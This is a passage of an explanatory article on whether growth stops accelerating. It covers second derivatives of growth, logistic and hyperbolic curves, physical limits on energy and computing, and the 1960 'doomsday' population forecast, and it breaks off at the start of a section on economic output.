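# Does technological growth ever stop accelerating? Second derivatives, S-curves and AI progress

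## What does it mean for growth to stop accelerating?

Growth accelerates when a quantity rises by more in each period than in the one before. Populations, economies, epidemics and technologies have all grown this way for long stretches, and so have several measures of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Whether the acceleration lasts depends on the kind of curve. In exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor every year, so its growth keeps accelerating. Some quantities grow even faster, with a percentage growth rate that itself rises. An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises faster and faster at first, then more and more slowly as it approaches a ceiling. In the early years it can be very hard to tell which of these curves a quantity is on.

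In everyday language, "exponential" often means only that growth is accelerating. In October 2025, Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* explained exponential growth as "number keeps going up faster", which also describes a parabola and the lower half of any S-curve. The same loose usage led to a dispute in early 2026. Ethan Mollick, a professor of management at the Wharton School, used the word "exponential" eight times in an essay on AI progress, and remarked in a separate post that the improvement was technically "logistic", the standard form of S-curve. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* objected that this was a significant concession, since exponential growth speeds up forever in absolute terms while logistic growth slows down and levels off. The objection is right about the long run, but it does little to settle whether progress is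 exponential now, because a logistic curve far below its ceiling is very nearly exponential.

### Two second derivatives

Let y be the level of some quantity, such as the number of people in a town. Its derivative y' is the increase per unit of time. The growth rate is that increase as a fraction of the level, g = y'/y. If a town of 1,000 people gains 100 in a year, y' is 100 people per year and g is 10% per year.

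Both of these can change, so there are two second derivatives. Absolute acceleration, y'', is the change in the yearly increase. Proportional acceleration, g', is the change in the growth rate. It is also the second derivative of the natural logarithm of y, because the first derivative of ln y is y'/y, the growth rate.

Suppose the town gains 105 people in its second year, after gaining 100 in its first. The yearly increase has risen, so absolute acceleration is positive. But the town began the second year with 1,100 people, so its growth rate fell from 10% to about 9.5%, and proportional acceleration is negative. It is therefore correct to say either that the town's growth is speeding up or that it is slowing down, depending on the measure.

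The long slowdown of US total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, is a real example of this. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that since the Second World War productivity has risen by a roughly constant amount each year, about 2.5% of its 1947 level. After some forty years the level had doubled, so the same increase was half as large in percentage terms, and after sixty years the growth rate was down to around 1%. An exponential fitted to the years 1947–1983 and extended to 2019 badly overshot actual productivity, while a straight line fitted to the same years stayed close. On this account, the percentage growth rate has fallen but the yearly increase has not. The strong evidence is for the United States; Jones and colleagues describe data from other countries as consistent with the same pattern.

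The two second derivatives can even have opposite signs permanently. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) projects that, in the distant future, living standards will rise by ever larger amounts while their growth rate falls towards zero. This happens because capital accumulates on top of productivity, so output per worker curves upwards even when productivity rises in a straight line.

One line of calculus connects the two measures. Start from y' = gy and differentiate with the product rule:

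y'' = g'y + gy' = g'y + g²y

Then divide by y:

**y''/y = g' + g²**

Because g² is always positive for a growing quantity, the yearly increases can keep getting larger while the growth rate g falls, as long as it falls slowly enough. Absolute acceleration ends only when the growth rate is falling as fast as its own square, or g' = −g². At a growth rate of 50% a year, the rate would have to fall by 25 percentage points a year. At 10%, a fall of one point a year is enough, and at 2%, 0.04 points. So the faster a quantity is growing, the more its growth rate can fall each year while the yearly increases keep getting larger.

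The yearly increase is the growth rate times the level. If the level rises by 1% while the growth rate shrinks by 1% of itself (from 10% to 9.9%, for instance), the yearly increase stays about the same. At its current growth rate g, a quantity takes ln 2/g years to double. In terms of doubling times, absolute acceleration ends when the doubling time is lengthening by about 0.69 years, a little over eight months, each year.

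The identity also implies that the inflection point, where y'' passes through zero and the yearly increase is largest, can only come after the growth-rate peak. At that peak, the growth rate stops rising and begins to fall, so g' is zero and y''/y equals g², which is still positive. Usage of "growth rate" varies in the literature. *Logistic growth model and modeling of factors for community case transmission* (2020), which deals with epidemics, uses the term for y' itself, so its "growth rate peak" is the inflection point.

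### The standard curves

Four curves turn up again and again in arguments about growth, and the signs of the two second derivatives are enough to distinguish them.

| Curve | Equation | Growth rate | Absolute acceleration, y'' | Proportional acceleration, g' | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y' = c | Falls as the level rises | Zero | Negative | No ceiling |
| Exponential | y' = ry | Constant, r | Positive | Zero | No ceiling, but finite at every date |
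| Logistic | y' = ry(1 − y/K) | Falls from nearly r to zero | Positive below K/2, zero at K/2, negative above | Negative throughout | Ceiling at K |
| Hyperbolic | y' = cy² | Rises with the level | Positive | Positive | Infinite at a finite date |

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, the slope of the line is the growth rate and the bend in the line is proportional acceleration. Exponential growth is a straight line and slower-than-exponential growth bends downwards, as *Is it growing exponentially fast?* explains for the early weeks of epidemics. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* shows a strong upward bend in the world's population from the year 0 until 1970, when annual growth peaked at 2.1%. Logarithmic charts are good for spotting changes in the growth rate but poor for judging absolute acceleration, because a quantity's yearly increases may still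 be getting larger when its line bends gently downwards.

The logistic curve deserves a closer look, because most claims that a trend "will turn out to be an S-curve" have it in mind. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised it in the 1830s to describe populations that run short of room. It is an exponential with a brake: the factor 1 − y/K is the share of the ceiling that remains unused, and it starts close to one and shrinks to nothing. Dividing the logistic equation by y gives the growth rate, g = r(1 − y/K). This falls in step with the level and vanishes at the ceiling, a property that *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) writes out in the same form. Differentiating once more gives the proportional acceleration:

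(ln y)'' = g' = −(r/K)y' = −r²(y/K)(1 − y/K)

This is negative at every level between zero and K. On a logistic curve the growth rate is already falling on the first day, and there is no growth-rate peak to wait for. Adding g² gives the other second derivative:

y''/y = g' + g² = r²(1 − y/K)(1 − 2y/K)

The last factor is zero when y = K/2, so the inflection point of a logistic curve is at half the ceiling. The yearly increase there is rK/4. A curve that starts at y₀ reaches this point at time ln(A)/r, where A = (K − y₀)/y₀.

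Take a ceiling of 100, r = 0.5 a year and a starting level of 1. Then A is 99, and the inflection point comes at ln(99)/0.5, or 9.2 years. (The rates in the table are instantaneous. A rate of 50% held for a whole year lifts a quantity by 65%, because the increase compounds along the way.)

| Year | Level | Growth rate | Increase per year | Fall in the growth rate, points per year | Fall needed to end absolute acceleration, points per year |
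|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 49.5% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 24.5 |
| 4.8 | 10 | 45% | 4.5 | 2.25 | 20.25 |
| 9.2 | 50 | 25% | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 13.6 | 90 | 5% | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 18.4 | 99 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

By year 4.8 the growth rate is 10% below its unhindered value of 50%, but the logistic has still reached 10, close to the 11 that a pure exponential with the same start and the same r would have reached. At the inflection point the logistic is at 50 and the exponential at 99, and the logistic's growth rate has halved to 25%. The growth rate is now falling at a rate equal to its own square, as the identity requires. After this point the quantity can't double again, because twice its level would lie above the ceiling, so *Logistic growth model and modeling of factors for community case transmission* treats the doubling time as meaningless from then on. Six years after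 the inflection point the level is within 5% of the ceiling.

### One exponent that puts the cases in order

The logistic has its ceiling written into the equation. A broader family of curves leaves the ceiling out and varies only the strength of the feedback:

y' = cy^k

The constant c sets the pace, and the feedback exponent k measures how strongly the level of a quantity drives its own increase. Dividing y' = cy^k by y gives the growth rate g = cy^(k−1), and differentiating that gives g' = (k − 1)g². Substituting this into the identity y''/y = g' + g² gives y''/y = kg². Absolute acceleration therefore has the same sign as k, and proportional acceleration has the same sign as k − 1.

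When k is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. The growth rate rises with the level and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Grosjean and Huillet (2016), in *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models*, give the solution for every exponent other than 1:

y(t) = (y₀^(1−k) + c(1 − k)t)^(1/(1−k))

For k above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and the level goes to infinity after a time of 1/((k − 1)g), where g is today's growth rate. A quantity growing by 2% a year has fifty years left if k = 2, and five hundred if k = 1.1. Few people take the infinity literally. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of what happens when AI helps to build AI, Ord (2026) treats it as a sign that something outside the model must take over before that date, and considers the model useful if it fits well until then.

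A rising growth rate does not by itself mean that a quantity is growing hyperbolically, though. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the quantity would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months. The second derivatives of the quantity and of its logarithm are both positive, yet the quantity is finite at every date. Under the equation y' = y ln y, the logarithm of y grows exponentially, so y grows far faster than an exponential but also never reaches infinity. The power-law family does not include these curves, so evidence that the growth rate is rising is not enough to show that growth would become infinite at a finite date.

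Growth is exponential only when k is exactly 1. Economists call this a knife-edge case because any other value, however close, eventually produces a different growth path. How much that matters depends on the time span. An exponent of 1.001, with growth starting at 2% a year, also leads to infinity, but only after fifty thousand years.

When k is between 0 and 1, the growth rate falls while the yearly increases still grow. With k = ½, the level rises as the square of time. Epidemics often behave like this, with y as the total number of cases so far and y' as the number of new ones. *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase* (Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell, 2015) fitted the exponent to the opening phase of 20 outbreaks and found an average of about 0.6. The exponent for the 1918 influenza in San Francisco was 0.98, close to exponential. For AIDS in Japan it was about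 0.5, which means that new cases rose linearly. The lowest value, 0.14, was for Ebola in the Liberian district of Bomi, where new cases hardly rose at all. Public-health models usually assume exponential growth at the start, so an exponent of 0.6 makes a large difference to a forecast.

Many of these estimates are imprecise. For Guéckédou in Guinea, where the 2013–15 Ebola epidemic probably began, the estimate is 0.71 with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 1.0, which is compatible with both steady exponential growth and growth whose relative rate was falling quickly. A total can also have a different exponent from all of its parts. Viboud and colleagues had found earlier that the epidemic's apparently exponential spread across West Africa was a sum of local outbreaks that started at different times, each growing more slowly than an exponential.

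At k = 0 growth is linear, as US productivity growth has been since the Second World War if Jones and his co-authors are right. When k is below 0, the yearly increases shrink as the level rises, and both second derivatives are negative. *When economic growth is less than exponential* (Groth, Koch and Steger, 2009) derives the same family of curves from how the growth rate changes. It defines growth as "regular" when g' = −βg², where β, the damping coefficient, equals 1 − k. For postwar income per person in rich countries, it estimates β at between 0.17, for the United Kingdom, and 1.43, for Germany. The corresponding values of k are 0.83 and −0.43, so British incomes rose by increasing amounts and German incomes by decreasing ones.

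Germany still grows more than Britain in the fitted formulas, because it started from a growth rate of 12.4% in 1951 and Britain from 2.3%. Over fifty years, the formulas multiply German income by about five and British income by a little under three. The sign of a second derivative indicates only whether growth is rising or falling, not how large it is. Groth and his co-authors also leave open whether damping is the right description, since the same data might show countries settling to a lower but constant growth rate.

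### An inflection point is not a ceiling

A quantity whose yearly increases have been growing must pass an inflection point before it can level off under a ceiling, so a physical limit on the level implies an end to absolute acceleration. But absolute acceleration can end without any limit on the level. For example, a quantity that grows exponentially until some date and then adds the same amount every year has stopped accelerating in absolute terms, but it will eventually exceed any given level.

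A quantity can grow without limit even if each year's increase is smaller than the last. With k = −1, the level rises as the square root of time, so a quantity that stands at 10 after one year reaches 100 after a hundred years and 1,000 after ten thousand. Groth and colleagues complain that growth theory tends to treat everything short of exponential growth as stagnation, even though there is a continuum between the two.

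Ord makes a related distinction between kinds of limit. A limit on the level produces a plateau, a limit on the yearly increase makes growth linear, and a limit on the growth rate turns faster-than-exponential growth into exponential growth. In the last case, proportional acceleration ends but absolute acceleration continues. The claim that "there must be a limit" is therefore incomplete unless we know what is limited.

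Acceleration can also resume after it stops. Philippon's long productivity series consists of straight segments whose slope changes in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. An observer in 1925 would have seen decades of constant increments, but would have been wrong to conclude that acceleration was over, because the increments grew larger around 1930.

When growth has a ceiling, the inflection point alone doesn't reliably determine its height, because different S-curves have their inflection points at different fractions of the ceiling. For a logistic curve, the fraction is half. *A Bertalanffy-Richards growth model perturbed by a time-dependent pattern* (2024) analyses a wider family of curves, in which one extra parameter moves the inflection point up or down relative to the ceiling. The Gompertz curve, another common S-curve, has the equation y' = ry ln(K/y), where K is the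 ceiling, and its inflection point is at K/e, about 37% of the ceiling. If the yearly increase peaks at a level of 50, the ceiling is 100 for a logistic curve and about 136 for a Gompertz curve.

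## Must acceleration end, and how far off are the limits?

A rising quantity with a ceiling must eventually stop accelerating. Suppose the quantity is y₀ today and is rising by m per year. If its absolute acceleration never turns negative, it keeps rising by at least m per year, so after t years it is at least y₀ + mt. It would therefore reach a ceiling K within (K − y₀)/m years. If it can't go above K, its absolute acceleration must turn negative by then.

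The same reasoning applied to the logarithm gives the latest date by which the growth rate g must begin to fall. If g never falls, the level stays on or above the exponential y₀e^(gt), which reaches K after ln(K/y₀)/g years.

These deadlines can be very loose. If a quantity is growing at 50% a year and has room to grow a thousandfold, its growth rate must start falling within 14 years, but the proof allows its yearly increases to keep getting larger for almost 2,000 years. The proof also doesn't determine at what level the curve bends or how it slows down. A quantity could grow exponentially to 99% of its ceiling and then level off almost at once, or it could bend at 1% and rise slowly for centuries.

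Above all, the proof assumes an upper limit. Physics sets one for energy and, with some qualifications, for computing. Whether it sets one for economic value is disputed.

### Energy

US energy use has grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. In 2011 the physicist Tom Murphy calculated on his blog, Do the Math, how long world energy use could keep growing at a slower 2.3% a year, which multiplies it by ten every century. He started from world consumption of 12 terawatts.

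| Energy source, fully used | Years until 2.3% growth exhausts it |
|---|---|
| Sunlight on all land, converted at 20% efficiency | 275 |
| Sunlight on all land, at 100% efficiency | 345 |
| Sunlight on land and sea, at 100% efficiency | 400 |
| The whole output of the Sun | 1,350 |
| All 100 billion stars in the Milky Way | 2,450 |

Going from 20% efficient solar panels to perfect ones, which thermodynamics forbids, multiplies the supply by five but buys only 70 years.

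Nuclear fusion would not help for long, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get hotter to radiate more. If the growth continued on Earth, surface water would boil in a little over 400 years, according to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*. Moving energy use off the planet would avoid this limit, but not the later ones in the table.

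Murphy calls the assumptions "deeply flawed" and expects energy growth to slow as population stabilises. The calculation shows that growth at this rate can't last, but its dates aren't forecasts.

### Computing

The limit that energy sets on computing depends on how much is available and how much each operation uses. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found that erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B·T·ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that this is because the underlying laws of physics never destroy information. An erased bit must either move to another part of the computer or end up in the random motion of molecules. At room temperature the minimum heat released is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures, the figure that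 Sharma (2026) uses in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a study of how much computing a civilisation's energy could support.

Present hardware is far from this limit. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that logic gates dissipate a thousand to a million times Landauer's bound each time they switch. For AI hardware as a whole, it puts the gap at a factor of 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰, because a language model carries out about a trillion arithmetic operations to produce each token (a word or part of one). Better gates could close only the smaller gap, and closing the rest would take algorithms that need far fewer operations.

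Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information, so it is also not quite a limit on computing. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation reversibly, without erasing anything, and so in principle with no minimum energy use. In practice a computer makes errors, and removing them takes energy.

For the kind of chip now in use, the limit is much closer. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, added up the least energy that a chip could spend on switching transistors and charging the wires between them. They repeatedly sampled each input from a range, such as 0.1 to 0.6 volts for the supply voltage. Their central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either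 way, which gives a range of 40 to 1,000 times. Efficiency had been doubling every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 200-fold gain takes about two decades. The estimate applies only to conventional digital silicon, which discards its energy as heat at every switch, and not to reversible, optical or analogue computers.

Lloyd's own limit applies to any technology. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a physical system to change from one distinguishable state to another, which shortens as the system's energy increases. A computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that uses all the energy in its mass, E = mc², for computing, and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. The machine would be a plasma at about a billion degrees. Even at one error per ten billion operations,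 clearing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. A kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

Around 2000, when Lloyd's paper appeared, computers performed about 10¹⁰ operations per second. If their speed doubled every two years, the pace he took for Moore's law, they would match the ultimate laptop in only about 250 years. Lloyd thought it highly unlikely that the trend would last that long.

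### Expanding into space

A civilisation that runs out of energy at home could look for more elsewhere, but it can't travel faster than light. *Natural Boundaries of Exponential Grow*, a post on the SL4 mailing list, argues that this limits growth. After t years, a civilisation expanding in all directions at light speed occupies a sphere whose radius is proportional to t. If matter is spread evenly, the energy within reach is proportional to the sphere's volume, and so to t³. Exponential growth, however slow, eventually overtakes t³.

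The speed of light ends exponential growth without ending absolute acceleration. For y = at³, the yearly increase is 3at² and the absolute acceleration is 6at, which is positive and rising. But the growth rate is 3/t, which falls from 3% a year after a century of expansion to 1% after three centuries and 0.3% after a thousand years. The feedback exponent k is 2/3.

The expansion of the universe eventually ends the absolute acceleration too. Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation* starts from the observation that this expansion is speeding up. If it keeps speeding up because of a constant energy of empty space, which is the simplest case, then galaxies beyond a certain distance recede faster than light and can never be reached. Only a finite amount of matter is then accessible, even in infinite time.

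In their simplified model, distances between galaxies grow exponentially at a rate H, and the matter that a civilisation expanding at light speed has reached by time t is proportional to (1 − e^(−Ht))³. This curve inflects at t = ln 3/H, about 15 billion years from now, when the civilisation has reached 8/27 of all the matter it will ever reach. The percentage growth rate of the matter reached falls from the start.

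Krauss and Starkman also calculated how much computing the accessible matter could support. They imagined self-replicating machines that travel outwards at nearly light speed, convert everything they find into radiation and send it back. This would yield about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, enough to process 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits over the whole future of the universe. They concluded that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years, which is 400 doublings at one every 18 months. That limit is generous, because in 600 years the machines would have travelled only 600 light years, and most of the energy in the calculation is billions of light years away.

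### Does value have a ceiling?

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, calculates that 2% annual growth for another 8,200 years would make the world economy 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its current size. The Milky Way contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and even at light speed nobody could get far beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's. Economic output is not a physical quantity, so this is a limit only if we assume that a single atom can't support that much value. An economy that doubled every year would reach that size in about 250 years, and one that doubled every month in about 20.

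Murphy calculated a nearer limit in Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011). He assumed that energy use levels off and that efficiency can at most roughly double, because engines and power stations that run on heat account for two-thirds of US energy use and are already within about a factor of two of their practical limits. For the economy to keep growing at 5% a year, activities that use hardly any energy would then have to make up 98% of it by the end of the century. Food, manufacturing and energy would become almost worthless by comparison, which Murphy finds absurd because everyone needs them and their supply is limited. If Ho and colleagues are right, a factor of two is too low for computing, but a higher figure would only delay the result.

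Readers of Do the Math objected that value is largely in the mind. One pointed to salt, which is essential to life and was once precious, but is now a negligible part of the economy. Murphy replied that energy is different, since every activity needs some. The reader's logic is stronger, because a ceiling on output requires a minimum amount of energy per dollar. Murphy's point shows only that the amount stays above zero, and it could keep halving forever without reaching zero.

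Another reader argued that money must at least be countable, and that writing down an output of x takes about log₂ x bits. This is a physical limit, but a very remote one, since with Krauss and Starkman's 10¹²⁰ bits the number could grow by 2% a year for more than 10¹²¹ years. Knowledge is more constrained if it means information that someone has to store, because it then can't exceed the number of bits available.

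In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky replies by asking what such an economy would be like. Karnofsky's example is a galaxy in which every atom is a person, and every second of that person's year is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. Growth of 2% a year would reach that level in about 9,150 years, and 1,200 years later it would require something 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky concedes that this is not a proof.

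A firmer argument starts from the conjecture that any region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states. Toby Ord mentioned it in a 2009 comment that came up again in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *This Can't Go On*. If the conjecture is true, and if the value of what happens in a region depends only on its state, then one of those states is the best and value has an upper limit. The argument doesn't show how high that limit is.

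### How much the height of the ceiling matters

A logistic curve with ceiling K, present level y₀ and initial growth rate r reaches its inflection point after a time ln(K/y₀ − 1)/r. When the ceiling is far above the present level, the −1 is negligible, so doubling the ceiling delays the inflection point by about ln 2/r, which is one doubling time. Even a large error in the estimated ceiling therefore causes only a modest error in the estimated date.

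Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and would double every year if nothing held it back. It reaches its inflection point after about 10 years if its ceiling is 1,000, and after about 20 years if its ceiling is a million.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,800 | 970 | 31,700 |
| 20 | 1,050,000 | 999 | 512,000 |

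For the first five years, the three curves are within about 3% of each other. Someone who knew only that the ceiling was at least a thousandfold away could infer almost nothing about those years, except that this ceiling would not end the growth.

Headroom of this size is realistic for computing. Data centres used about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, on Sharma's figures, so giving them all of it would allow about 400 times as much computing. The 200-fold gain in chip efficiency would raise that to about 80,000 times, which is between the two ceilings in the table. Nobody would devote all the world's energy to data centres, but capping their share at 10% would bring the inflection point forward by only three or four doublings.

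By the same rule, disagreements about the ultimate limits hardly matter. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds tighter than Lloyd's by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing. A billion is about 30 doublings, so at one doubling every two years, the larger correction takes about 60 years off Lloyd's 250.

The rule depends on the curve, however. A Gompertz curve's percentage growth rate falls noticeably from the start. If it begins with the same growth rate as the example above and has a ceiling of 1,000, doubling the ceiling delays the inflection point by about three years instead of one. The ceiling matters even less with hyperbolic growth than with logistic growth. With a feedback exponent of 2 and an initial growth rate of 2% a year, a quantity grows from a thousand to a million times its starting level in 18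 days.

Other obstacles can also slow growth long before it reaches a distant limit. Murphy fitted a logistic curve to US energy use and found an inflection point in 1971 or 1973, depending on the method, and a ceiling of a little over 4 terawatts, far below the 7,000 terawatts that sunlight on the world's land could supply.

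## What did world population and economic output do?

World population grew faster and faster for centuries, and then its growth slowed, though the world had not run out of food or space. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in *Science*. They calculated that the population would become infinite on that date if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years.

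They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted a hyperbola to them. With N as the number of people and t as the year, the result was:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The term in brackets is the number of years left. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the remaining time halves. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. In the form y' = cy^k, the feedback exponent k is 2.01, so the growth rate rises almost exactly in proportion to the population.

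The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). Von Foerster also didn't expect the formula to hold until then. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster wanted to show that a model with fixed rules is hopeless for prediction, and that people should act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

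The world had about 8.33 billion people on that day, a figure interpolated between the United Nations projections in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026). The table compares the formula with the UN's mid-year figures, in billions.

| Year | Formula | UN figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
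| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For over thirty years the formula underestimated world population. In 1987 Umpleby, a systems scientist who followed the forecast for decades, published *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms finds that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

The growth rate fell below the forecast much earlier than the total did. In the formula, the growth rate equals 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 1.9% in 1974 and 3.1% in 1994. Actual growth was faster than the formula's rate during the 1960s, dropped below it in about 1974, and was down to 1.5% by 1994. But the extra people added in the 1960s and early 1970s kept the total above the curve for another twenty years, so the forecast would still have seemed to be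 doing well in 1987 to anyone who checked only the total.

The data never firmly fixed the date at which the fitted curve reaches infinity. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the exponent changes. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) reports that Johansen and Sornette, using data up to 2000, got acceptable fits for 2030, 2040 and 2050, with exponents between 0.88 and 1.14.

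### When each kind of growth peaked

According to current UN figures, the growth rate of the world population peaked in 1963, at 2.28% a year. The largest yearly increase came in 1990, when the world gained 93.7 million people. The UN projects that the population will peak in 2084, at 10.29 billion.

A small revision to the data could move the first date by several years, because the growth rate in the World Bank's *Population Growth for World* was 2.12% in 1963 and still 2.10% in 1971. The second date is more certain, since the World Bank's *Population, Total for World* also shows the largest increase between 1989 and 1990, at 91.6 million.

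The identity y''/y = g' + g² explains the long gap, because yearly increases shrink only once the growth rate is falling by more than g² per year. We can check this for each period with the UN figures.

| Period | Growth rate | Average change in the growth rate, points per year | Threshold, −g², points per year | Yearly increase, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–1978 | 2.28% to 1.74% | −0.036 | −0.039 | 72.9 to 74.8 |
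| 1978–1990 | 1.74% to 1.76% | +0.001 | −0.032 | 74.8 to 93.7 |
| 1990–1999 | 1.76% to 1.35% | −0.046 | −0.022 | 93.7 to 81.9 |
| 1999–2012 | 1.35% to 1.27% | −0.006 | −0.017 | 81.9 to 91.3 |
| 2012–2026 | 1.27% to 0.83% | −0.031 | −0.010 | 91.3 to 68.9 |

Until 1978 the growth rate was falling at almost the threshold speed, and the yearly increase barely rose. The growth rate then held steady for twelve years, so the yearly increase rose by a quarter. After 1990 the growth rate fell at about twice the threshold speed, and the yearly increase shrank.

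The yearly increases then grew again from 1999 to 2012, although the growth rate was still edging down. Absolute acceleration has therefore crossed zero three times since 1990, and the second peak in the yearly increase came within 3% of the first. By 1999 the largest yearly increase was already in the past, but that did not mean the increases would keep shrinking.

The UN moved its projected date for peak world population earlier in both its 2022 and 2024 revisions, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). The 2019 edition projected that the population would still be growing in 2100, at 10.9 billion. The 2022 edition put the peak in 2086, and the 2024 edition put it in 2084. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier.

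Some researchers expect world population to peak much sooner. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author project a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on their work. They examined birth trends in more than 200 countries and territories and found none where the long decline had clearly stopped.

Yakovenko proposed a curve for world population that follows a hyperbola until about 2000 and then bends to a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030. The curve closely fits the record from 1700 to 2023. But the World Bank series that Yakovenko used for recent decades stood at 8.215 billion in mid-2025 and was rising by about 75 million a year, so the population would have passed the predicted peak within a few months.

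### More people, more ideas, more people

Most animals compete with one another as they become more crowded, but people can communicate and act together. Von Foerster and his colleagues chose a hyperbola because they thought this might make a larger population better at keeping its members alive. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer developed a related idea into a theory of long-run growth.

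Kremer's first assumption is that everyone can use an idea once one person has had it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. His second assumption, from Thomas Malthus, is that before modern times better technology did not make people richer for long, because the population grew until income per person fell back to subsistence.

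With A as the level of technology and a and b as constants, the first assumption is A'/A = aN and the second is N'/N = b(A'/A). Substituting one into the other gives:

N'/N = abN, or N' = abN²

This is hyperbolic growth with a feedback exponent of exactly 2, close to the 2.01 that von Foerster found. Yakovenko derives a slightly more general version, N' = N/T + N²/C, where T and C are constants. The first term dominates while the population is small, so growth starts exponential and later becomes hyperbolic.

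Kremer also looked for evidence in places that had lost contact with one another. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the population of Flinders Island, the smallest of the five, had died out. This order matches their land areas, as the theory predicts, but there are only five cases, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals.

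The loop works only if extra output turns into extra people, and in the twentieth century it stopped doing so. In this change, called the demographic transition, death rates fall first and birth rates follow some decades later, and the population grows unusually fast in between. Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026) gives 3.78 births per 100 people in 1950 and 1.71 in 2025. Subtracting the UN's population growth rates from these figures implies that deaths fell from about 2.0 to 0.9 per 100 people over the same period. Because births fell by much more than deaths, population growth halved.

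Our World in Data reports that the number of children per woman fell from over five in the 1960s to 2.3. The total population responds slowly because today's parents belong to large generations. The number of children under five peaked in 2017, according to Our World in Data's *Population Growth*, but the UN expects the total population to peak in 2084.

Cohen says the forecast failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula does leave this out, but the criticism is a little unfair to the paper, which called for bringing the average family down to just above two children. The world is now close to that figure without the control mechanism the paper proposed.

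The formula failed because higher incomes stopped leading to more births, although a larger population could still produce more ideas. No curve fitted to world population before 1960 could have shown this change, because the old link between income and births still held for most of the world. But French birth rates had been falling since around 1800, and by the 1930s several European countries were having too few children to replace their populations. To predict the change, a forecaster would have had to study why people have children, country by country, and then guess that the rest of the world would follow.

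### Economic output

World output is population multiplied by income per person, so it could have kept accelerating after population growth slowed. Once technology no longer produced more people, it raised income per person instead.

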